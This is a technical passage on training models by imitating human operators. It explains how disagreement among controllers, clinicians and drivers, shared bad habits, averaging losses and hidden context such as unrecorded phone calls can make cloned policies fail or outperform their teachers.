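*Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) describes in detail the test that produced the manual solutions. The 14 participants each played ten two-minute scenarios. Four contained the same conflict, and the other six were included to hide the repetition. In the repeated conflict, two aircraft approached the centre of the sector at right angles, at the same speed and from the same distance, so that neither was the obvious one to turn. All traffic stayed at one level, so participants could resolve the conflict only with turns and speed changes.

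Eight of the 14 participants acted first on aircraft A twice and on aircraft B twice. At the level of the individual command, then, most of them looked inconsistent. Westin and colleagues went on to describe the solutions in other ways, including:

- which aircraft the participant turned, and in which direction
- whether the turned aircraft passed in front of the other or behind it
- which aircraft ended up ahead, whichever one had turned
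- whether the participant acted on one aircraft or both

A participant counted as consistent if the same pattern appeared in at least three of the four repetitions. Every participant met this criterion under at least one description.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because almost any group would pass such a test. With only two options, a person tossing a coin would choose the same one at least three times out of four in 62.5% of cases. A person who turned one aircraft each time, picking both the aircraft and the side at random, would count as consistent on at least one of the choice of aircraft, front or behind, and which aircraft ends up ahead about 91% of the time.

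A stricter and more informative test is whether a participant made the same choice all four times. If each choice were a coin flip, one participant in eight would do this on average, or fewer than two of the 14. Three participants always chose the same aircraft, which is close to chance. But six always passed on the same side, four of them behind the other aircraft and two in front. Six or more would do so by chance only about 0.5% of the time. That probability is somewhat too low, because the researchers looked at several descriptions before this one stood out, but the pattern still looks like a real personal rule. Three of the four who always passed behind turned aircraft A twice and aircraft B twice, so they seem to have cared about passing behind and not about which aircraft they turned.

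Asking controllers about their preferences would not have shown how often they turned aircraft B to the right, behind aircraft A. This was one of the most common solutions in the simulator, making up 34% of the total, but nobody proposed it in a questionnaire afterwards. Four participants said they would turn A behind B.

### What to use as the label

These results affect how a designer should label the records. A controller might always turn one of two aircraft, A and B, behind the other without minding which. If the label is the command, half the records are labelled "turn A" and half "turn B". A model can then do no better than give each command a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 per example and an agreement rate of 50%. If the label is "turn one behind the other", a model can reach a loss of zero and an agreement rate of 100% on the same records.

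With a broader label, however, something else must choose the aircraft and the heading. The label may also group actions that a controller would want to keep apart. For example, "A ends up ahead of B" covers both turning B behind A and turning A in front of B. According to research that Westin reviews, passing in front is riskier and takes more calculation and monitoring.

The right breadth for a decision label may also depend on the conflict. Westin reanalysed the manual solutions from Shannon, where the geometry and the surrounding traffic favoured one solution in each conflict. In one of the four conflicts, all 16 participants sent the same aircraft ahead in at least three of their four attempts, but the group's 64 solutions took 19 different forms. In another, more than half the participants showed no consistent choice about which aircraft should go ahead, so a label based on that choice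 would be noisy there even though it captures agreement in the first conflict.

Timing also varied. In the Swedish test, eight participants stepped in within the same 15-second window every time, while the rest spread their actions over 22 to 35 seconds. This supports Bastas and Vouros's view that the exact second of a command is partly arbitrary. It gives less support to their 250-second window, because the widest spread is only 70 seconds even after doubling to account for the simulator running at twice normal speed. An alert turned the conflicting aircraft amber, which probably brought the responses closer together, so the spread could be wider in real operations.

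Participants used more than one command in 22 of the 56 solutions. In 13 solutions, two commands came within ten seconds of each other, which Westin and colleagues interpreted as a single plan, such as turning both aircraft a little to share the delay. Some of the others were probably repairs after a first turn had failed. If a designer keeps only the first command, the data will include only half of each deliberate plan, and will include failed turns without their corrections.

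### Consistent controllers and good ones

A controller can make the same mistake every time, so consistent decisions aren't necessarily good ones. But consistency and quality may be related. Westin cites a simulation by Thomas and colleagues with 12 controllers, in which those who had more and longer losses of separation also tended to be less consistent, with a moderate correlation.

Experience doesn't guarantee good decisions either, at least on unfamiliar equipment. *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, by Borst, Westin and Hilburn, reports an early MUFASA trial that compared three retired controllers with two aerospace students. The controllers lost separation in half of the scenarios, while the students never did. Five people are too few to show much about controllers in general. The controllers also had a lower-resolution screen and were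 sceptical of a new display that the students already knew. An expert's skill may depend partly on familiar tools and traffic, so recordings from an experimental workstation may contain worse decisions than the same people would make at their usual workstations.

### Eleven consultants and the same sixty cases

Disagreement between experts is easier to isolate in intensive care, because researchers can give many of them identical information. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used data from 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital, who each rated the same 60 hourly snapshots of patients on a scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Each snapshot consisted of six numbers: the doses of two drugs that support the circulation, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen level in the blood, blood pressure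 and heart rate.

Researchers usually measure such agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The consultants' κ was 0.383, which is about what two people would get if they agreed on half the cases and chance alone would produce agreement on 20%.

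All the consultants saw the same six numbers, so different circumstances cannot explain their disagreement. Part of it came from personal style. One consultant placed 3.3% of the cases in the middle category, C, and 10% in E, while another placed 36.7% in C and 1.7% in E. Both still rated consistently enough for a model to learn their ratings fairly well. No consultant rated the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the remaining disagreement was random.

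Sylolypavan and colleagues then trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings. They ran all 11 models on 2,600 cases from a hospital in Bern, half from patients who left intensive care alive within the hour and half from patients who died within the hour. The models disagreed more than the consultants had. The average κ between pairs was 0.255, and the lowest was −0.01, slightly worse than chance. The models agreed less about the patients who left alive (0.21) than about those who died (0.28). The models trained on the two consultants with contrasting styles had a κ of 0.27. A hospital would therefore get a noticeably different model depending on which consultant's ratings it used, and nothing in the training data would show which model was better.

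The usual remedy, taking the majority vote on each case, worked badly here. The model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants was right in about 25% of the Bern cases. When Sylolypavan and colleagues dropped the consultants whose ratings a model could not reproduce well and took the majority vote of the rest, the resulting model was right in about 44% of cases and beat almost all the models trained on individual consultants. They conclude that designers should check how well a model can learn each expert's labels before combining them.

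This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is thin. Ratings that are easy to learn are not necessarily good, since they may just follow a crude rule. The test also counted only A as correct for patients who left and only E for those who died, so every rating in between was wrong. A majority vote may lose extreme ratings, so it could score badly on this test even if its ratings were reasonable. In a later version with five hours of data per patient and more lenient cut-offs, the selected majority was only slightly better than the full one. There were just 60 training cases, with few rated E, and stable patients often stay in intensive care for longer than an hour. The evidence that the consultants disagreed is stronger than the evidence for the advice. However, they disagreed about how ill patients were, and their choices of treatment could vary more or less than those ratings.

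### Workload, fatigue and local practice

Most operators work under changing pressure, which appears to affect their decisions. In the MUFASA experiment, controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests that they may not have fully examined the advice under time pressure, but each conflict appeared at only one traffic level, so part of the difference may come from the conflicts themselves. It is also unclear whether controllers become less consistent when busy. The reports on the Swedish test cite Thomas and colleagues as evidence that they do, but Westin later reported that the correlation was not significant.

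Other research that Westin reviews describes controllers as more cautious when they are busy or tired. They step in earlier and resolve a conflict at once instead of waiting to see how it develops. This may well be optimal for a tired controller, since it leaves less to remember, but it can be a poor example for a model, which doesn't get tired.

Controllers' habits also differ between centres. When EUROCONTROL developed CORA, a tool meant to offer controllers a list of possible solutions, controllers in Lisbon preferred to turn aircraft and those in Malmö preferred to change their altitude, according to Westin. Each habit may suit its own airspace. A model trained on pooled records from both centres needs the centre as an input, or it will treat the difference between them as random variation.

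Training may have a similar effect. In the repetition study, the trainees mostly turned their chosen aircraft to the right, whether it was A or B. The experienced controllers usually turned A to the left or B to the right, and either turn took that aircraft behind the other.

### A rule that most drivers broke

In all these cases experts disagreed with one another. A bad habit that nearly everyone shares is harder to spot, because the records agree. For stop signs, the law gives an independent standard for spotting one. In *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022), a study of type 1 diabetes and driving, a reviewer classified video clips of 3,004 encounters with stop signs, recorded on people's everyday trips. The drivers stopped completely in 1,140 and rolled through slowly or did not stop at all in the other 1,864 (62%). These drivers may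 not be typical, but a few careless people are unlikely to account for so many violations.

Whether the rolling stops were errors depends on the standard. If a full stop is a safety constraint, 62% of these examples are wrong. But a driver who can see that the junction is empty may think a full stop wastes time. The log contains the same slow roll whether the driver checked the junction carefully or never looked.

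Some drivers want automated cars to make rolling stops too. In interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla users recalled that the company's driver-assistance software used to roll through stop signs until the American road safety regulator intervened. One user found the full stops less natural, and another was using the software less because of them. The interviews don't establish whether the software had learned to roll through stop signs from drivers or its designers had programmed it to. Either way, behavioural cloning on records like those from the diabetes study would teach software to do so. A designer who wants full stops has to remove the rolling stops from the training data or impose the rule separately.

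## What a model learns when the recorded actions are not optimal

Two flights at the same level are heading straight for each other at equal speeds, 40 nautical miles apart. Suppose that in conflicts like this one, 60% of controllers turn the first flight 30 degrees right and 40% turn it 30 degrees left. Either turn resolves the conflict, because the aircraft then pass about 10 miles apart. A model trained on these records may learn to turn right, to choose between right and left at random, or to turn 6 degrees right, the average of the recorded turns, which would leave only about 2 miles between the aircraft. The outcome depends on the training loss and on the rule that converts the model's output into an action, and more records of the same kind won't change it.

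### Averaging probabilities and averaging actions

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training can minimise the loss separately for each observation. For one such observation, let p(a) be the share of operators who respond with action a, and let q(a) be the model's probability for that action. The average log loss is

−Σ p(a) log q(a) = −Σ p(a) log p(a) + Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

The first sum on the right does not depend on the model. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Log loss is therefore smallest when the model gives each action the probability with which operators took it, here 0.6 for the right turn and 0.4 for the left. If several operators contributed equally to the records, p is the plain average of their individual probabilities. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) starts from this fact in its theory of models that outperform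 the people they imitate.

A model trained with squared error outputs a single number, f. If m is the operators' average action, the average loss is

E[(a − f)²] = E[(a − m)²] + (m − f)²

The first term is the spread of the operators' actions, which training cannot reduce. The second is zero when f = m, so minimising squared error gives the average action. In the example, that is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 30 = 6 degrees right. The loss for this turn is 864, against 1,440 for a turn of 30 degrees right, so training moves the model from a safe turn towards an unsafe one.

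Absolute error, another common choice, gives the median action. Here that is the 30-degree right turn, but the median can fail too. If 40% of controllers turn the flight left, 40% turn it right and 20% climb it without a turn, the median heading change and the median level change are both zero, so a model with separate outputs for heading and level would leave both unchanged.

### Outputs that can represent both turns

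Training with log loss recovers the operators' probabilities only if the model's output can represent them. Designers often restrict the output to a single bell curve over headings. The curve that best fits the example peaks at 6 degrees right and has a standard deviation of about 29 degrees. Choosing the heading at the peak gives the unsafe turn again, and about 38% of headings drawn at random from the curve would fall within 15 degrees of straight ahead.

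The simplest remedy is to divide the headings into ranges, perhaps 10 degrees wide, and have the model predict a probability for each range. Each turn then keeps its own probability. But the number of classes grows quickly when an action has several parts. With 36 heading ranges, 10 levels and 5 speeds, there are 1,800 combinations, and most will have few examples or none.

A mixture model keeps the continuous scale by adding up several bell curves, each with its own weight, centre and width:

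q(a) = w₁ N(a; μ₁, σ₁) + w₂ N(a; μ₂, σ₂)

A mixture model trained with log loss on the example should learn one curve centred at 30 degrees right, with weight 0.6, and another centred at 30 degrees left, with weight 0.4. The designer then has to pick one of the curves, because the average of the whole mixture is still 6 degrees right.

Generative models such as variational autoencoders and diffusion models take random numbers as an extra input. Different numbers can produce different actions, such as a left or right turn, so the designer doesn't have to fix the number of options in advance. Finding the most likely action is harder with these models, since it usually means generating many actions and seeing where they cluster.

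All these models can still switch between options over time. If a model chooses afresh every 5 seconds, two successive choices in the example will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The problem fades once the aircraft has started to turn, because recorded flights that were already turning right mostly kept turning right. But the tracks show no sign of the instruction until the pilot responds. A designer can avoid the switching by adding earlier instructions to the observation, or by having the model choose a whole plan at once.

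### Sampling and taking the most likely action

Sampling from the model picks each action with its learned probability, so it turns the flight right in 60% of cases. The alternative is to always take the most likely action, which here is the right turn. A temperature setting, τ, covers the range between these rules, usually by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one. The right turn has probability 0.6 at τ = 1, about 0.69 at τ = 0.5, and about 0.98 at τ = 0.1.

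Both turns are safe, so the choice hardly matters in this conflict. It matters a great deal when some of the recorded actions are bad, because sampling reproduces the operators' errors as often as the operators made them. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model which samples from the averaged probabilities cannot outperform its best expert, since its expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards. The proof covers single decisions and assumes that every expert faces the same range of situations.

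A model that takes the most likely action is in effect choosing the action most common among the operators. The resulting policy can perform better than every operator or worse than all of them.

### Splitting the performance gap

Let π_op be the policy that acts with the operators' pooled probabilities. The model's performance gap then has two parts:

J(π) − J(π*) = [J(π_op) − J(π*)] + [J(π) − J(π_op)]

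The first bracket is the operators' gap from the optimum, which cannot be negative as long as the operators meet the safety constraint. The second bracket is the difference between the model and the operators, and it is negative whenever the model outperforms them.

The table shows both parts for a single decision where any wrong action adds 10 minutes of delay, assuming the model has learned the probabilities exactly.

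| Operators' actions in the situation | Operators' own gap | Difference if the model samples | Difference if it takes the most likely action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% choose the right action, 20% err | 2 minutes | 0 | −2 minutes |
| 40% choose the right action, 60% share a bad habit | 6 minutes | 0 | +4 minutes |
| 40% make the same error, 60% split evenly among three good actions | 4 minutes | 0 | +6 minutes |

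Suppose the model learns to choose the operators' most common action. If operators err independently 20% of the time, that action is right in every situation, and the model's total gap from optimal falls to zero. But if 60% of operators share a bad habit, the most common action is wrong every time, so the model errs more often than the operators did.

In the last row, most operators act well, but the model always errs because the good operators split among several actions, leaving a bad action as the most common one. Whether the model is right can therefore depend on how the designer defines the labels. The 19 forms of solution to one of Westin's Shannon conflicts suggest that such splits are likely in practice. A designer could group similar actions and have the model choose the most likely group, then an action within it.

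How often the model errs depends on how operators' errors are spread across situations, not only on their average error rate. If operators err 20% of the time in every situation, a model that takes the most common action in each situation never errs. If they never err in two thirds of situations but make the same error 60% of the time in the remaining third, their average error rate is still 20%, but the model errs in a third of cases. This second pattern could plausibly occur in a control room, because operators tend to err more in hard situations.

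The amount of data also matters. With five records of a situation and a 20% chance of error in each, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time, and with 15 records about 0.4%. But if most operators share a bad habit, more data makes the result worse. If 60% of them have the habit, it is the majority action in 68% of sets of five records and about 98% of sets of 101. Real situations seldom repeat exactly, so the model has to pool records of similar ones, and the result depends on how accurately it identifies them.

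### Managers who were right on average

Management scientists in the 1960s were familiar with the idea that a model copied from people's decisions could outperform those people. Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, examined how managers set production and employment levels. He took rules that calculate these levels from inputs and estimated their coefficients from the managers' past decisions, without modelling costs. He tried this on about half a dozen cases. Remus (1974), in *Utilization of an Executive Decision Game to Test Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory*, lists ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint plants in the Boston area among them.

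Bowman argued that experienced managers are about right on average but erratic from one decision to the next, and that the erratic part costs more. Remus works out when this is true. Suppose the cost of a decision rises with the square of its distance from the best one, at a rate c. If the manager's decisions miss the best one by Δ on average (the bias) and have a standard deviation of σ around their own average, the expected extra cost is

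c(Δ² + σ²)

Scatter therefore adds more cost than bias exactly when the bias is smaller than one standard deviation. A rule that always follows the manager's average removes the scatter term, σ², and leaves the bias term, Δ². For example, if the best output is 1,000 tubs of ice cream and the manager's decisions average 1,030 with a standard deviation of 60, the rule removes 80% of the extra cost. If they average 1,080 with the same standard deviation, it removes only 36%.

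Averaging works here because Bowman's cost surface is a bowl with one lowest point, so an output between two reasonable outputs is also reasonable. It fails with the two turns because the cost surface for the conflict has a low point on each side and a peak in the middle. Squared error is therefore much better suited to choosing a quantity, such as how much to produce or how far to turn once the side is settled, than to choosing between distinct solutions.

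Later tests supported the rules more than the claim that bias hardly matters. According to Remus, two studies using a production-scheduling game found that the fitted rules could outperform the players, but that poor results came from both bias and scatter. In *Testing Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory Using a Competitive Gaming Environment* (1978), he then fitted rules to students' decisions on price, marketing and production volume over eight rounds of a competitive business game. Lower-ranked teams were more erratic and more biased. The game has no known best strategy, so Remus had to measure bias against rules fitted to players' behaviour, which would not have revealed a bias common to all the teams.

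Some of the apparent scatter in operators' decisions also reflects skill. Kunreuther's *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making* (1969) compared a rule based on average past behaviour with an electronics firm's actual production plans. The rule did considerably better than the managers' initial plans, which they made with little information about future sales. But the managers did clearly better than the rule when they revised their plans using reliable information on sales of specific items. A rule that lacks this information averages out well-informed adjustments as if they were errors.

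### Models of expert judges

Psychologists found the same effect in judgements about people. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings of 861 patients by 29 clinical psychologists, who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, he fitted a linear rule that predicted the clinician's ratings from the scores. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses in the fitting, so the rule could learn only from the clinician.

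The models' predictions correlated better with the actual diagnoses than the clinicians' own ratings did in 86% of comparisons. When Goldberg fitted the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the clinicians in 72% of comparisons.

The gain was small, however. The average correlation was 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for their models, while the best linear rule, fitted to the diagnoses, reached 0.46. Consistency recovered only about a sixth of the difference. Goldberg's formula for a model's advantage over its clinician helps to explain this:

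advantage = G × R_e × (1 − R_s) − C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

R_s measures how well a linear rule reproduces the clinician's ratings, and R_e measures how well the best linear rule predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between the predictions of these two rules. C is the correlation between what each rule leaves unexplained, so it captures any skill the clinician has beyond a linear rule. The first part of the formula is what the model gains by applying the clinician's rule consistently, and the second is the skill it loses by being linear. With the average values (G = 0.68, R_e = 0.46, R_s = 0.77, C = 0.08), the first part is about 0.07 and the second about 0.05.

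The model's accuracy is G × R_e, or 0.31. Perfect consistency cannot raise it further, because the remaining shortfall comes from the weights the clinician gives to the scores. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians raised accuracy to 0.35, since it also cancelled some of their individual quirks. A model fitted to that average was no more accurate, because averaging had already removed most of the random error. The averaged ratings were still well short of 0.46, so the clinicians probably shared much of the error. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that a model will copy misconceptions the judges share.

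A further comparison casts doubt on how much these models learned from the experts. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes describes tests of linear rules with random weights. He and Corrigan fixed only the direction of each input's effect in advance, for example that higher test scores predict better grades, then drew 10,000 sets of weights at random for each of five studies. They also tried equal weights. The table gives the correlations with the true outcome.

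| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
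| Value of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better in every study. A model can therefore beat an expert without learning anything valuable from the expert's weighting. In Dawes's view, people are good at choosing which factors to consider and knowing whether each predicts a higher or lower outcome, but bad at combining them.

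The one published exception Dawes knew of came from Libby, who asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right in 74% of cases and their models in 72%. Goldberg then rescaled the inputs, many of which had very skewed distributions, and found that 72% of the models now beat their officers. So the result can depend on how a researcher prepares the inputs. These tasks also suit linear rules unusually well, because a higher score generally moves the prediction in the same direction whatever the other scores are. But in conflict resolution, whether a right turn helps can depend on where every other aircraft is.

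### The clean-up effect in control

Michie's "clean-up effect", seen in the flight simulator study, is the same phenomenon in a task where each action changes the next situation. The decision trees in that study sorted recorded moments into groups with similar conditions and assigned each group its most common action. If the pilot left the stick alone in 170 of a group's moments and moved it in 30, the rule for that group is to leave the stick alone.

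Voting removes rare actions, which produces a smooth autopilot if the 30 movements were twitches. But if they were necessary responses to something the tree cannot distinguish, the autopilot loses them too. The "no action" models in the CODA project failed for this reason. A designer therefore needs other evidence that the rare actions are errors.

Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018) ran a more controlled test in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*. They trained a model to compare the task that a scheduler chose at each moment with the tasks left waiting. On artificial problems, the model learned a good version of the demonstrator's rule even when the demonstrator chose wrongly up to 20% of the time. This result matches the favourable row of the table above.

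They also report that their model outperformed the average human expert at assigning defences against anti-ship missiles, on a statistically significant share of scenarios. In this case, the model learned from 15 perfect schedules produced by experts, so it copied people at their best, a level the average expert did not always reach. Unlike a vote, selecting or weighting better demonstrations requires some measure of quality.

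### Chess players and simulated experts

Zhang and colleagues tested the voting explanation with chess. They took games from a public database of about a billion and trained networks to predict the next move, each network only on games between players below a certain rating. The training data included the moves and results but no board, rules or ratings. Zhang and colleagues then measured the networks' strength in 300 games against a chess engine.

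The networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 reached ratings of roughly 1,500 at low temperatures, where they nearly always took the most likely move. As the theory predicts, they surpassed the players they were trained on only at these temperatures. For the weaker network, lowering the temperature raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40%. In some positions the gain was more than 5 percentage points, which suggests that the benefit comes largely from avoiding individual players' blunders at a few important moments.

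The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player is like a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, while a 1,500-rated player isn't a noisy version of a 2,000-rated one. Moves in the higher-rated games were indeed less varied, though the researchers could measure this only in positions that occurred often, mainly openings and endgames. Another possible explanation is that 1,500 is near the limit for a network of this size playing without a board, since the two successful networks ended at about the same level.

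Teachers can also complement one another. If five controllers each know one of five sectors perfectly and guess at random among four actions in the others, each is right 40% of the time overall. In every sector, the right action receives 40% of the pooled choices and each wrong one receives 20%, so the most common action is always right. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which requires the controllers' guesses to be random outside their own sectors. If the other four controllers all had the same wrong idea about a sector, they would outvote the one who knew it.

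Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested such voting in an artificial setting. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, and created 100 simulated experts who each had 20% of the facts right. A small language model trained on the experts' statements answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. With ordinary sampling, its accuracy was close to 20%. The right answer needed only to be more common than any single wrong one, and it usually was, because the experts' errors were independent random substitutions that rarely coincided.

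Abreu and colleagues note that real people often share misconceptions, so a vote is not always enough. They describe another way to surpass the experts, which relies on people speaking mostly about what they know. For two experts a and b, it requires that

E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is an expert's expected reward in a situation and g is the probability that a record of that situation came from that expert. In plain terms, the better expert must also supply more of the examples where that expert is better. A control centre that gives its hardest sectors to its most skilled controllers would tend to meet this condition. One that uses quiet night shifts to train newcomers would have the opposite problem in its records of quiet traffic.

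### Errors that operators share

Controllers at one centre often learn from the same instructors, follow the same procedures and use the same displays. Their errors are therefore likely to coincide more often than those of chess players rated below 1,300, who learn in many different ways, or those of the simulated experts, which were independent by design. The trainees who mostly turned their chosen aircraft to the right, whichever aircraft it was, may be a harmless example of this.

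Always taking the most likely action removes independent errors, but it can exaggerate a habit that most people share. In the stop-sign records, drivers failed to stop completely in 62% of encounters. If a model could not tell the encounters apart, sampling its actions would reproduce that rate, while always taking the most likely action would make the car roll through every sign.

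## What happens when the records omit what the operator knew

A cloned model can also fail when every recorded action was right. Suppose the direct route through a sector crosses a military training area, which was active on 50 of the 200 days in the records. On those mornings someone telephoned the controller, who turned each flight 20 degrees right to go around the area. On the other 150 days, the controller left flights on the direct route. The log contains tracks, flight plans and instructions but no telephone calls, so the model's input is the same on both kinds of day.

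The model learns to give the turn a probability of 0.25 every day if it is trained with log loss, and to turn 5 degrees if it is trained with squared error. After 60 nautical miles along the route, a 20-degree turn has taken a flight about 22 miles to the side, and a 5-degree turn about 5. If the area extends 15 miles to that side of the route, a flight that turns 5 degrees makes a needless detour on quiet days and still enters the area on active ones.

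| | Quiet days (150) | Active days (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Straight on, correct | 20 degrees right, correct |
| Model that averages | 5 degrees right, a needless detour | 5 degrees right, enters the area |
| Model that samples | Needless detour for 25% of flights | 75% of flights enter the area |
| Model that takes the most likely action | Straight on, correct | Every flight enters the area |

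The average log loss can't fall below about 0.56 per flight, however many records there are. Adding one input, whether the area is active, would let the loss fall to zero.

The same records could come from a centre where the area is never active and controllers simply prefer the wider route a quarter of the time. A model that samples from the controllers' probabilities would then do as well as they did, as the split of the performance gap in the previous section assumed. If the controllers were instead acting on a call that the records omit, the model does worse, because it assigns detours at random rather than on the days when the area is active. The safe policy for a model without the call is to send every flight around the area, but it won't learn this by imitation because no controller did so when the area was inactive.

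### Three different failures

In this example the model cannot tell two situations apart. A model can also fail when its input contains the real reason for the action. It may rely on a signal that accompanies the action without justifying it, or repeat the previous action because actions usually persist. The braking examples in the table come from research on driving, and the others are hypothetical.

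| Failure | Braking | Medication | Aircraft commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot tell two situations apart | The driver saw a tail light that the recording does not show | A colleague phoned through a laboratory result, and the clinician halved the dose | A caller told the controller that the area was active |
| It relies on a signal that accompanies the action | It brakes when the dashboard brake light is on | It gives a drug when the record shows a nurse preparing the pump | It turns a flight when the display already shows the new heading |
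| It repeats the previous action | It stays stopped after the traffic light turns green | It keeps last hour's dose while blood pressure falls | It leaves a flight on its heading while a conflict develops |

Designers need to know whether the system lacks information the operator used or relies on a misleading signal, because fixing one problem can worsen the other. Adding inputs to supply the missing information may also introduce a misleading signal, and removing inputs that mislead can also remove the only evidence of why the operator acted.

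### Why more input can make a policy worse

The dashboard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The light comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so in the records it predicts braking almost perfectly. A model can reach a low training loss by braking whenever the light is on. But on the road, the light comes on only when the model itself brakes, so it stays off and the model never starts to brake. If the designer masks the dashboard, the model has to learn from the pedestrian ahead instead.

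The misleading signal can also be a coincidence in the scene rather than an effect of the action. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the bowl instead of the cup, and then fail when someone moves the bowl.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs in five simple control tasks and video games. All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well or failed completely. In Pong, the extra input reduced both the prediction error and the score.

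Wang and colleagues tested driving models in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that received its car's past path predicted held-out actions better than one that did not. When driving, however, it covered about half the distance (145 versus 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 versus 3.4), though the collision counts varied widely.

Switching a brake light on by hand and seeing whether the driver brakes can show whether the light causes braking or merely accompanies it. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same distinction for settings where some measurements, such as laboratory tests, arrive late. To work in new situations, a policy must reproduce what the expert would do if someone set the state to a certain value, which can differ from what the expert usually did when the state happened to have that value.

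### When imitation works despite hidden context

A policy can sometimes match an expert's average result even when the expert saw more than the policy does. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) works out when this is possible from a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what.

Ordinary behavioural cloning works if the model's input includes everything that directly influenced the operator's action, and no hidden factor affects both that action and something else in the causal diagram. A weaker condition is also enough. Let X be the action, Y the outcome and Z some set of the available inputs. Suppose we remove the arrows that leave X, so that the action has no effect. If X and Y are then independent given Z, a policy trained to match P(x | z) will do as well as the expert on average.

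The chosen inputs must account for every hidden reason that affects both the action and the outcome. The telephone call violates this requirement, because it changed the controller's action and the activity it reported makes the direct route dangerous. A preference for the wider route does not violate it, because it affects only the action. The records can be identical in both cases, so the designer has to tell them apart using knowledge of the control room.

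If the diagram is all the designer knows, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim illustrate a violation with highway traffic filmed by drones, which do not record the tail light of the car in front. In their simplified version, the visible situation and the tail light are each 0 or 1, and the driver should accelerate exactly when the two match, which the driver always gets right. Given only the visible situation, the chance of a match is 50%, so the model learns to accelerate half the time. It reproduces the recorded frequencies perfectly but is right in only 50% of cases.

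In another highway test, an extra input made the clone match the driver less well, even though the clone's actions did not affect that input. The driver responded to the tail light, the outcome depended partly on the weather, and a car in the left lane braked in response to either the tail light or bad weather. If that car brakes while the tail light is off, bad weather is the more likely explanation. Knowing whether it braked therefore creates a statistical link between the tail light and the weather, and so between the driver's action and the outcome. A clone that used this input produced a clearly different distribution of outcomes from the driver's, with a distance of 0.29 between the two, where 0 means identical. Without the input, the distance was 0.002.

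Both results concern single decisions. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the conditions to sequences of actions, where choosing the wrong inputs can also bias the policy.

A designer who also uses the recorded probabilities can sometimes match the expert's average result even when the diagram alone is not enough. But the designer still needs a credible diagram, and drawing one for a busy control room would be hard.

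### The model's own actions are not evidence

Suppose a designer tries to make up for the missing call by adding the day's earlier flights to the model's input. The route has ten flights a day. In the records, the first flight's path shows whether the area is active, so the model can predict the other nine instructions perfectly. It predicts the first correctly on 75% of days, so its overall agreement rate rises from 75% to 97.5%.

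When the model controls all ten flights, it sends the first one straight on because that is the more common action. When the second arrives, the input shows that an earlier flight went straight on, which happened only on quiet days in the records. So the model sends the second flight straight on too, and then the other eight. Even on active days, all ten flights enter the area.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the error. A controller's action is evidence of what the controller knew. The model chose its action without that knowledge, so the action carries no information about the area:

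P(active | the controller went straight on) = 0

P(active | do(the model went straight on)) = 0.25

The "do" means that the action was chosen independently of the hidden context. A model that ignores this independence treats its own guess as evidence and becomes certain that the area is quiet.

When a model treats its own choices as the expert's, the error can outweigh direct evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates the expert without this information plays machine 3 and gets no payout. That result should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best by three (0.25/0.75). But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies the odds by six (0.6/0.1), so they double despite the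 failure.

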